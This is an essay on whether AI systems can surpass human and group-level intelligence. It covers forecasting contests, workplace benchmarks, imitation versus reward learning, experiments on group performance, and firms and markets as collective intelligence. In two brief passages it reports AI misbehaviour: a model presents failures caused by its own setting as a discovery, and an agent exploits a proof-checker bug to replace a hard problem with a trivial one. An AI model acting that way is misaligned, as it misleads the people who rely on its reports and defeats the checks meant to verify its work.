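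*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. At fair odds, the chance of multiplying money that much is at most about 1 in 57,000, so luck is a poor explanation unless tens of thousands of people tried. But such a profit would show only that the AI was better than the people it bet against, who may not have been very good.

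### A tie at the limit or on the way past it

We would expect the bots and the professionals to tie if both were near the limit of what anyone can predict. We would also expect a tie if the bots were improving steadily and happened to be passing the professionals in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts that another year or two of results will show which is happening.

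The main evidence for a limit in forecasting comes from a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote. On questions about sports and film revenues, prediction markets did only 3 to 6 per cent better than simple statistical models. Perhaps the simple models already used nearly all the available information, but both methods may have missed the same things. Sports and film also have many similar past cases, which suits simple models unusually well.

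Disagreements between the teams would provide a quicker test. Given the same information, there is only one best forecast, so two teams at the limit would nearly always give the same probabilities. If they give different ones, averaging them shows that there was still room to improve. Let *a* and *b* be the two forecasts, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

((*a* + *b*)/2 − *y*)² = ½(*a* − *y*)² + ½(*b* − *y*)² − ¼(*a* − *b*)²

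The squared error of the average forecast is therefore lower than the average of the two teams' squared errors by a quarter of the squared difference between their forecasts. If the teams typically disagreed by 20 percentage points, averaging would reduce the squared error by 0.01. Changing a forecast from 60 per cent to 70 per cent when the true chance was 70 per cent would reduce the expected squared error by the same amount. Anyone with both teams' forecasts could calculate the reduction from averaging without waiting for another season.

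The bots gained nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but only one point in the following season. This apparent levelling off could easily be random variation masking a further gain of several points. A steady three-point lead over the professionals would take about four seasons of the same size to distinguish from noise. If the bots' score stayed near zero for that long while AI systems kept improving at other things, a limit shared by bots and professionals would become the better explanation. A score of +10 would mean that the professionals had been well short of the limit. If that lead held on geopolitical questions, it would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

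The comparison will get harder to interpret if professionals start to rely on the bots. The professionals' scores would rise along with the bots', and the two could stay tied even while both improved. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed their human teams only simple tools, so a fair test of their prediction would compare the bots with people who do not use advanced AI.

### Work without an answer key

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI systems can do its employees' work. In an October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of these expectations on average.

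Epoch would have rejected every piece of the models' work or sent it back for changes, and the models may have met mostly the easier expectations. A 65 per cent score therefore did not mean that they could do 65 per cent of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on the length of their output, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about those models.

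*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. But if the two rounds are comparable, the best score was still rising, by 17 points in less than a month.

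Epoch's test will also tend to understate what AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a task that involved making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this work. AI will keep failing a test that drops each task once AI can do it, no matter how many jobs AI takes over.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original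 papers' authors rejected both write-ups.

This is a realistic test, since nobody could have included the answers in the agents' training. But it covers only two papers, and a researcher who has spent months on one approach may judge another harshly. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the agent used Claude Opus 4.8, which was not the best model by the end of the year. It would also help to know how far a good human researcher could get in six days.

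Other tests gave similar results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, adds that the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, even though METR found that their ability on checkable tasks was still growing exponentially. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also concludes that it cannot yet, based on early results from another test.

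AI has nevertheless improved quickly at some work that only people can grade. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work, and that the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the top score rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in eight months.

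It is hard to say whether the gap is growing, because METR measures progress on checkable tasks by how long they take people, while the freelance test counts acceptable projects, and nobody knows how many hours of task length correspond to one percentage point. Scores that require every part of a job to be right can also make progress look slow for a long time and then very fast. In a test of long office projects, Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 3 per cent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. If a task has twenty independent criteria and a model meets each one 84 per cent of the time, it will meet all of them on about 3 per cent of tasks. If it met each one 97 per cent of the time, it would meet all of them on about 54 per cent.

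These results fit better with a problem in how AI systems learn than with the theory that people are already near the best possible performance in matters of judgement. If that theory explained AI's difficulties, AI systems would do about as well as good employees and then stop improving. They are still below that level and improving.

### How imitation could cap a model

A language model first learns by imitation. Given part of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. It then receives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the word the writer used. The penalty is 2.3 if *p* is 10 per cent and 0.1 if *p* is 90 per cent. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this for trillions of words.

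The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each word. If 30 per cent of people who write down the answer to a sum get it wrong, a perfect imitator that knows nothing else about the writer will also get it wrong 30 per cent of the time. It would have to get worse at imitation to get better at sums, so training on human work might cap a model at roughly human level.

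Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a way round this in *Transcendence*, an experiment with chess. They trained models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000 or 1,300. When the models picked each move about as often as those players did, they played at about the same level. When the researchers made them choose only the most likely moves, they reached about 1,500. They improved because weak players make different mistakes. If 60 per cent of players find the best move in a position and the rest make various errors, a model that always picks the most common move will find the best move there every time.

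This kind of voting fails when most weak players make the same mistake, because the mistake is then the most common move. A third model, which Zhang and colleagues trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not play better than those players, apparently because their games were less varied. Voting also cannot produce a move that none of the players would consider. So imitation can take a model past the individuals it learns from, but there is no reason to expect it to lead to a proof that no mathematician has been able to find.

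### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a human example. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right once. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.125. In one common method, training raises the probability of the steps in the right attempt with a strength of 0.875 (1 minus the average) and lowers the probability of the steps in each wrong attempt with a strength of 0.125.

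This procedure does not depend on how a person would solve the problem, so it has no built-in tendency to stop at human level. However, the model needs some successes to learn from. If all eight attempts fail, each one scores exactly the average, so training does not change the model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned Go from random play in 2017, avoided this problem by playing against itself, since every game has a winner. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search used these suggestions to look several moves ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind trained the network to predict the eventual winner and the move the search chose. This improved the network, which improved the next search.

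Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can play millions of games and determine the winner of each. Mathematics is similar when a program can check the proof. Forecasting questions also have answers, though people have to wait for them and chance makes them noisy. One company has trained a model on 100,000 such questions. Graphic design and research planning have no comparable way to check results, which would explain why AI systems are weakest there.

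Language model training has come to rely more on reward. Genewein and colleagues report that, over the past year or so, the later stages of training, which often consist of reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use at least as much computing power as imitation. If imitation has kept AI systems near human level, this shift should weaken that effect, at least where results can be checked reliably.

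### Whether reward adds new abilities

A model trained with rewards still starts from one that learned by imitation, known as the base model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rewards teach the model anything new. They let both kinds of model try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given a few hundred. Yue and colleagues concluded that rewards mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce.

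The arithmetic of repeated attempts makes this less surprising. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise the chance per attempt to 80 per cent, a huge practical improvement, but it can hardly raise the chance over 256 attempts. If it also makes the model abandon an unusual approach that works on a few other problems, the model will solve fewer problems in total when given 256 attempts at each.

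Liu and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *ProRL* by training a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed at every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model could then apply longer sequences than it had practised. Training it to imitate correct examples did not have this effect. These results suggest that rewards can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, although the individual operations came from earlier training.

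The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. A base model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so in one sense training can never add a new ability. But if a proof needs ten steps and the base model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right, it will find the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance to 90 per cent per step, the model will find the proof in about one attempt in three. For practical purposes that is a new ability, even though the base model could already produce the proof.

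Yue and colleagues' finding is better evidence of a limit on learning than of a limit on ability. A model cannot learn from a problem it never solves, so its training has to include easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. In Go, self-play raises the difficulty automatically, because the opponent is always about as good as the player. In mathematics, an AI company has to find or invent a suitable series of problems, but the results of 2026 suggest this difficulty did not stop AI at the level of the best mathematicians.

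For open-ended work, the company also needs a substitute for the checker. It can ask people to grade the model's work, or train another model to predict their grades, but then the model learns to produce what people *think* is good. This could create a ceiling near human level, though it would be set by what people can recognise, which may be much higher than what they can produce. Mathematicians could quickly recognise a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after failing to find one for 87 years, but a long-term business strategy is much harder to judge in advance.

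An automatic checker may not solve the problem, because a capable system can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI agent found a bug in a proof checker that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one. They think the lack of reliable ways to grade general ability beyond the human level, which they call the "evaluation problem", could slow or stop progress.

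### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner raises a more fundamental worry about an abstraction barrier, that an AI trained on human concepts may never form new ones. Present models learned the concepts of force and causality from the writing of people who had discovered them. Lerchner argues that somebody has to experience the physical world to turn it into symbols, and that computation alone can only rearrange those symbols. On this view, AI systems have done well on tests because people wrote the questions using concepts the systems had already learned.

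In the DeepMind report's thought experiment, a model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, but neither would any person from that time. Einstein's theory came 228 years after Newton's *Principia*, and thousands of people contributed experiments and mathematics in between. A fairer test would give many copies of the model telescopes and laboratories, and let them build on one another's work. If they still made no progress, that would be good evidence for the barrier.

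Game-playing programs provide some evidence that progress does not stop at the level of the best humans. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) identified patterns in its internal activity that did not appear in human games, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four leading grandmasters studied these positions along with AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions of the same kind. AlphaZero had apparently formed useful concepts that the best players lacked.

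Lerchner could reply that people had already turned chess into symbols by defining the board, the pieces and the rules, whereas a physicist has to work out what the basic concepts should be. That difference is real, but it doesn't prove that only a mind with experiences can do the physicist's work. A computer connected to cameras and instruments can already group similar measurements and learn which groupings help it predict the next one. We don't yet know whether that could ever lead to a concept as useful as force, and experiments are more likely to answer that question than a theory of consciousness.

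If AI systems had to test every new concept in the laboratory, waiting for results would slow them down, but it would not hold them at human level, because human scientists have to wait for the same experiments. AI systems could also start with the large amounts of data that scientists have collected but never fully analysed.

The best evidence that AI had passed the barrier would be a new definition rather than a new proof. Nineteenth-century mathematicians invented the concept of a group while studying equations, and physicists later used it to classify particles. If scientists used a concept from an AI system to solve problems that nobody had given the system, it would be hard to argue that the system had only rearranged human ideas.

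## Experiments on groups of people

A machine that outperforms every individual might still be worse than a group, so it matters how much people gain by working together. Psychologists have measured this gain for small groups. The gain depends on the task and on how often members make the same mistakes.

### What voting and averaging can gain

Suppose that 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority is right if at least 51 people are, and the chance of that is

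Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 101. The sum comes to about 98 per cent. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument for majority voting in 1785. It also works in reverse, because if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right just 2 per cent of the time.

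Averaging people's guesses works in a similar way. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a competition at a livestock fair, where 787 people had guessed how much meat an ox would yield. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the right answer was 1,198. Most people's guesses were further off, but some were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled out.

How much averaging helps depends on how similar people's errors are. Let σ² be the variance of each person's error and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors. The average of *n* guesses combines *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, so the variance of its error is

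[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

The last term shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows, but ρσ² stays the same. If ρ is 0.3, a crowd of any size is worth at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent judges.

| People in the crowd | Worth in independent judges if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
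| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Correlated errors also limit voting. Suppose all 101 voters repeat the same newspaper's answer on 30 per cent of questions and decide independently on the rest. If the newspaper is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 87 per cent of the time, and a million voters would raise that to just 88 per cent.

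*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that people's judgements are often not independent. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students in Zurich estimated figures such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. When they could see one another's answers, their estimates became more alike, but the average did not become more accurate. Copies of a single AI system may make mistakes that are even more alike.

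### Groups against their best member

People can also talk to each other and correct mistakes. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several experiments from the 1920s to the 1950s in which groups mostly beat individuals. In one from 1932, groups of four solved many more logic puzzles than people working alone. When a group rejected a suggestion on the hardest problems, the suggestion was usually wrong, and it was usually rejected by someone other than the person who made it.

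A group can beat a typical individual simply because it is likely to include someone who is good at the task. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, and a group accepts the solution as soon as anyone finds it, a group of four will succeed 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). A harder test is to compare the group with the best of four people who work separately.

Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*, ran this test on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. They recruited 1,231 people to work alone or in groups of three or six, and compared each group with the same number of people who had worked alone. Groups did better than a randomly chosen person in 93 per cent of the conditions, but better than the best person in only 26 per cent. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best person to 60 per cent better, depending on the task.

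This standard is slightly unfair to groups, because the best of six scores is partly luck and a manager couldn't have known in advance who would score highest. But even a group that beats its best member may be inefficient. When asked to think of ways to categorise food, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, but with three or six times as many people.

The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether the task had an answer that people could check. Groups were good at making words from a set of letters, since everyone can see whether a word is valid. They had no advantage over the best individual at writing advertisements, and they did particularly badly at moral dilemmas. Hu says in Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals* that bringing together different perspectives is inefficient and can cause conflict, although people often expect it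 to make groups best at ambiguous problems.

Groups also did better when they could divide the work. The Computational Social Science Lab's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform* describes an earlier experiment in which people assigned imaginary students to rooms under various restrictions. On the most complex versions, groups achieved more per minute than the most efficient individual because their speed more than made up for a loss of quality.

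### A general factor of group performance

If a group's performance depends mainly on how its members cooperate, adding cleverer members might not help much. The best-known evidence for this comes from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They tested whether groups that do well on one mental task also do well on others, as individuals tend to.

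In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. They then played draughts against a computer. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.28. A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the scores and correlated at 0.52 with the draughts results.

The 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. If *k* tasks all have a correlation of *r* with one another, the first factor accounts for

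(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variation. Five tasks with a correlation of 0.28 give 42 per cent, but five completely unrelated tasks would still give 20 per cent. The better evidence for a general factor is that it predicted how groups would do on a new task.

The second study had 152 groups of two to five people. Across both studies, the group factor had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It had a correlation of 0.26 with the members' average score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups did worse if a few people did most of the talking.

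These results are too imprecise to show that intelligence matters less than social skill. With 192 groups, the true correlation for average intelligence could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3, and the range for reading emotions overlaps most of that. Woolley and colleagues also found that intelligence predicted performance on an architectural design task when people worked alone (a correlation of 0.33) but not reliably when they worked in groups (0.18), though chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

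In three studies of 312 people, published in 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found almost the opposite. Individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group scores, and neither the number of women nor equal turns at speaking made a reliable difference. The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Bates and Gupta used tasks that resembled ordinary IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters and completing patterns, while Woolley and colleagues included typing and moral judgements.

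In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from 487 groups and concluded that a single general factor could not explain much of the variation across a wide range of tasks. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé says that group performance depends on several things, including leadership, communication and decision-making skill.

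*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples. Every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, but every attempt by independent researchers had at least partly failed. The independent studies were few and some used only three tasks, so this pattern doesn't prove bias, but most of the evidence for the factor comes from one network of researchers.

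In the largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), from the same network, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How well a group collaborated was the best predictor of the factor, followed by individual skill. Carnegie Mellon University said that collaboration was about twice as important. However, researchers measure collaboration while the group is working, so it is likely to be more closely related to the group's score than a skill test members take alone. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all the studies in the analysis used the team's own tests and about half were unpublished, and that the analysis left out other studies, most of which reached different conclusions.

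Another way to test how much ability matters is to choose the members of each group deliberately. In *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023) first tested 1,200 people on the room assignment task and on reading emotions. They then formed 196 groups of three with different combinations of scores. Average skill had three times as large an effect on a group's score as reading emotions did, and skill was nearly twelve times as important for predicting the scores of new groups. But they had measured skill on the same task the groups would do, which gave it a large advantage over a general intelligence test.

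| Study | Groups | Measure of members' ability | Measure of group performance | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues | 192 | Average intelligence | General factor | Correlation of 0.15 |
| Rowe and colleagues, review of five samples | 366 | Average IQ | A separate task | Correlation of 0.06 (range −0.08 to 0.20) |
| Three older reviews, combined by Rowe and colleagues | Not given | Average IQ | Various tasks | Correlation of 0.28 |
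| Almaatouq and colleagues | 196 | Average skill at the same task | Score on the task | Standardised effect of about 0.4 |
| Bates and Gupta | 106 | Individual IQ | Tests similar to IQ tests | About 80 per cent of variation |

The link between members' ability and group performance is strongest where the group's task resembles the test its members took. Members' ability therefore probably matters a lot when a group's work draws on that ability, and less when the work depends on typing quickly or agreeing on a moral judgement. Researchers still dispute whether there is a single group factor. Even supporters such as Kommol, Riedl and Woolley now describe a more complicated structure. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025) finds that a model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning fits the data better than the alternatives they tried.

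### Diversity against ability

In a 2004 paper, Lu Hong and Scott Page used a computer model to make a different argument against relying on the most able people. They placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each one a random value up to 100. A simple program searches for high values using three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11. It looks that many places ahead, moves if it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, each program starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when none of them can find a higher value.

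Hong and Page compared groups of the ten best individual programs with groups of ten random ones. The groups of the best programs reached an average value of about 92.6, and the random groups reached 94.5. The best programs tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places, which is another form of correlated error.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that they summarised as diversity trumping ability. It assumes that whenever one program gets stuck short of the highest value, some other program in the pool can make progress. A large enough random group will include a program that can make progress from each of these sticking points, so it is certain to reach the highest value. If the pool is large enough, a group of the best programs will consist entirely of copies of the single best one, so they will all get stuck at the same points.

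In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as originally stated. She argued that the corrected version was trivial, since it amounts to little more than the claim that a group certain to find the answer beats one that isn't. She also thought the random groups in the simulation benefited from randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that differences in step lengths did predict a group's success in the simulation. Thompson's criticism of the theorem still seems right, because the theorem's assumptions guarantee the result.

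Ability also matters little in the simulation because the values around the circle are random, so a program whose step lengths work well on one circle has no particular advantage on the next. Patrick Grim and colleagues showed in 2019 that the best programs can beat the randomly chosen ones if neighbouring points have similar values, which lets a good method work on many problems. Human expertise often carries over in this way, and a good engineer's methods usually work on the next bridge too. When Almaatouq and colleagues tested people, average skill was about five times as important as diversity of skill for predicting a group's score, and a mixture of problem-solving styles had no detectable effect.

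### Teams of forecasters

Forecasting tournaments gave groups much more time than most laboratory experiments. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a contest to forecast geopolitical events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning project, and randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to teams that discussed their forecasts online. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals in the first year. Teams were only about 10 per cent more accurate than a simple average of the forecasts made by people working alone, so averaging gave much of the benefit without any discussion.

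Tetlock and Mellers put the most accurate 2 per cent of forecasters together in teams, where they were about 50 per cent more accurate than they had been alone. The elite teams also easily beat ordinary ones. This is evidence that groups of able people do better than groups of average people, but the elite forecasters knew they had qualified for a special group, which may have made them work harder.

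Teams can also combine facts, which averaging does badly. Suppose an event seems 50 per cent likely until three people each learn a different, independent piece of evidence. Each piece alone raises the probability to 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average forecast is still 70 per cent, but someone who knew all three facts would multiply the odds to get 343 to 27, or 93 per cent. For this reason, the project's statisticians moved the average forecast closer to 0 or 100 per cent. This helped less with the elite teams, whose members had already told one another most of what they knew.

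Groups don't always share facts so well. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four choose a candidate for a student office. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information. When each member knew only some of the best candidate's good points, most groups chose someone else, because they mainly discussed what they all knew. The forecasting teams, by contrast, had months to look for new facts and could see from regular scores when they had missed something.

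### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people voted on the team's moves, with a day to decide each one. Four strong young players suggested moves, and one of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, published detailed analysis with other experts. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

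The World played far better than most of its voters could have, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Much of the team's strength came from Krush and the people who analysed positions with her, rather than from voting. Near the end of the game, Krush's recommendation arrived too late for one of the votes, and the World chose a move that lost quickly. Kasparov also had a slightly unfair advantage, because he could read the public discussion of his opponents' plans.

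One game is weak evidence, but there are clear reasons why voting is a poor way to play chess. A move is often good only as part of a plan, and if different people win the vote on different days, the result can be half of one plan followed by half of another. Voting also fails when most voters miss the right move. Suppose that a plan takes ten steps, with two choices at each. On nine of them, each of 101 voters has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but on the tenth each has only a 20 per cent chance. The majority will almost certainly get the tenth step wrong and ruin the plan. A single player with a 95 per cent chance of being right at each step will complete it about 60 per cent of the time.

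Some older experiments fit this explanation. AI Impacts reports that groups in a 1938 study were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. A solver can fill in one answer at a time, while someone who makes a crossword has to fit every word to the others. In a 1952 study of games like twenty questions, where each question should build on the last answer, groups of four did no better than groups of two.

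Groups therefore do well when their members can cancel out one another's errors or contribute different facts, but badly when a problem needs a long series of insights that no single member can complete. A group can still help with such a problem if its members can check each step, because one person can then safely continue from where another stopped.

### From small groups to institutions

Most of these experiments involved two to six people who worked together for a few hours and often hadn't met before. An aircraft manufacturer has tens of thousands of employees and may spend a decade on one design. It can hire specialists, keep written records, and replace managers who do badly. It can also divide its work and use market prices, which the laboratory groups could hardly do.

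The time a group has spent together can by itself change its results. Kommol and colleagues found that their model fitted best in established groups, whose members had learned how to work together. A 2015 study described by AI Impacts found that groups with a shared history were better at detecting lies than newly formed ones. But large organisations also have problems that a group of three strangers doesn't, such as rivalry between departments and reports that leave out bad news. The experiments can't show whether the advantages outweigh the problems.

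The experiments also provide little evidence about what would happen if a group gained a member far more able than any person. If IQ has a standard deviation of 15, the average IQ of three randomly chosen people has a standard deviation of only about 9. A weak correlation between average IQ and group performance therefore describes the effect of fairly small differences within the human range. Kasparov was much better than almost everyone on the World team, but he played against it, and nobody measured how much better the team would have played with him on its side.

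## Firms, markets and science as collective intelligence

Some writers argue that institutions have been superintelligent for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk in which the economist Glen Weyl gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things that people cannot do alone. The idea goes back at least to 1651, when Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man". Genewein and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Richard Danzig that bureaucracies and markets are forms of artificial intelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They think the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent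 than he was".

This is true only in a limited sense, according to AISafety.info, a website that explains the risks of AI. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because those jobs split into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity.

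A reader of AI Impacts' page on group intelligence proposes a stricter test. When a strong chess program makes a move that looks bad to an amateur, the amateur should assume the move is good. Nobody trusts companies that much, and share prices often jump when a company drops a policy that investors had long thought was a mistake. By this test, no company is superintelligent. However, a company can make mistakes that outsiders notice and still do things that none of them could do.

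### A chip that nobody could design alone

The Blackwell processor, which the American company Nvidia announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. An engineer who placed one every second would need about 6,600 years to place them all. Nvidia's engineers instead describe what the circuits should do, and software from other companies works out where most of the transistors go. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. In each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce ultraviolet light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus the light onto the silicon.

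The people who polish the mirrors for chipmaking machines don't need to know how a transistor works. Suppose that making a chip takes fifty specialities and that each takes ten years to master. One person would need 500 years to learn them all, but fifty people could learn one each in ten years. Specialisation makes an organisation's knowledge far broader than any individual's, but its knowledge of optics may still be no deeper than that of its best optics specialist.

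All these companies also depend on millions of people they never deal with, such as tin miners. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) explained how prices coordinate them. He argued that a central planner could never gather all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it concerns passing circumstances that only someone on the spot knows, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship.

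Hayek's example was tin. If a mine closes and the price of tin rises, a chip factory that needs tin keeps buying it, while a food company switches to another kind of can. That raises the price of the substitute, so its other users economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any know why tin has become scarce.

A cleverer planner would still need the local facts to overcome Hayek's objection. But prices have limits too. A higher price gives ASML a reason to use less tin, but its engineers still have to find a way to do it. The reader of AI Impacts' page makes a similar point about nuclear power, that nobody knows how to get a reactor design by spending a hundred million dollars on a market. A market can only reward the people who work out the design.

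### Knowledge that outlives its holders

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their dominance mainly to cumulative culture, in which each generation learns the methods of the previous one and adds a few improvements. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They copied the local Yandruwandha people in eating a fern called nardoo, but apparently skipped some of the steps that make it safe, and grew weaker despite having plenty to eat. The Yandruwandha had prepared it safely for generations without knowing that raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1.

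Evans and colleagues use the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term "cultural ratchet" for the way knowledge builds up, so that nobody has to work all of it out again. Writing makes this buildup more reliable, but it doesn't capture everything people know. For years Intel made each new chip factory match the one where its engineers had developed the process, because nobody could be sure which details mattered. When TSMC was preparing a factory in Arizona, it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train the local workers.

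Institutions can also correct mistakes that their members fail to notice. Intel struggled for years in the 2010s to make its next generation of chips, and in 2020 Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its computers with its own, which TSMC made. The better method spread even though Apple's customers knew nothing about either factory. Managers can also help people correct their own work. Weyl's example is Kaizen, a Japanese system in which factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process so they could improve their part of it.

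Science relies partly on peer review, in which other researchers check a paper before a journal publishes it. In a 1998 experiment, Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent reviewers a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses, and the average reviewer noticed two. If three reviewers each had an independent 25 per cent chance of noticing each weakness, together they would notice 58 per cent on average. Researchers discover many other errors only when they try to build on a result and fail.

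### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

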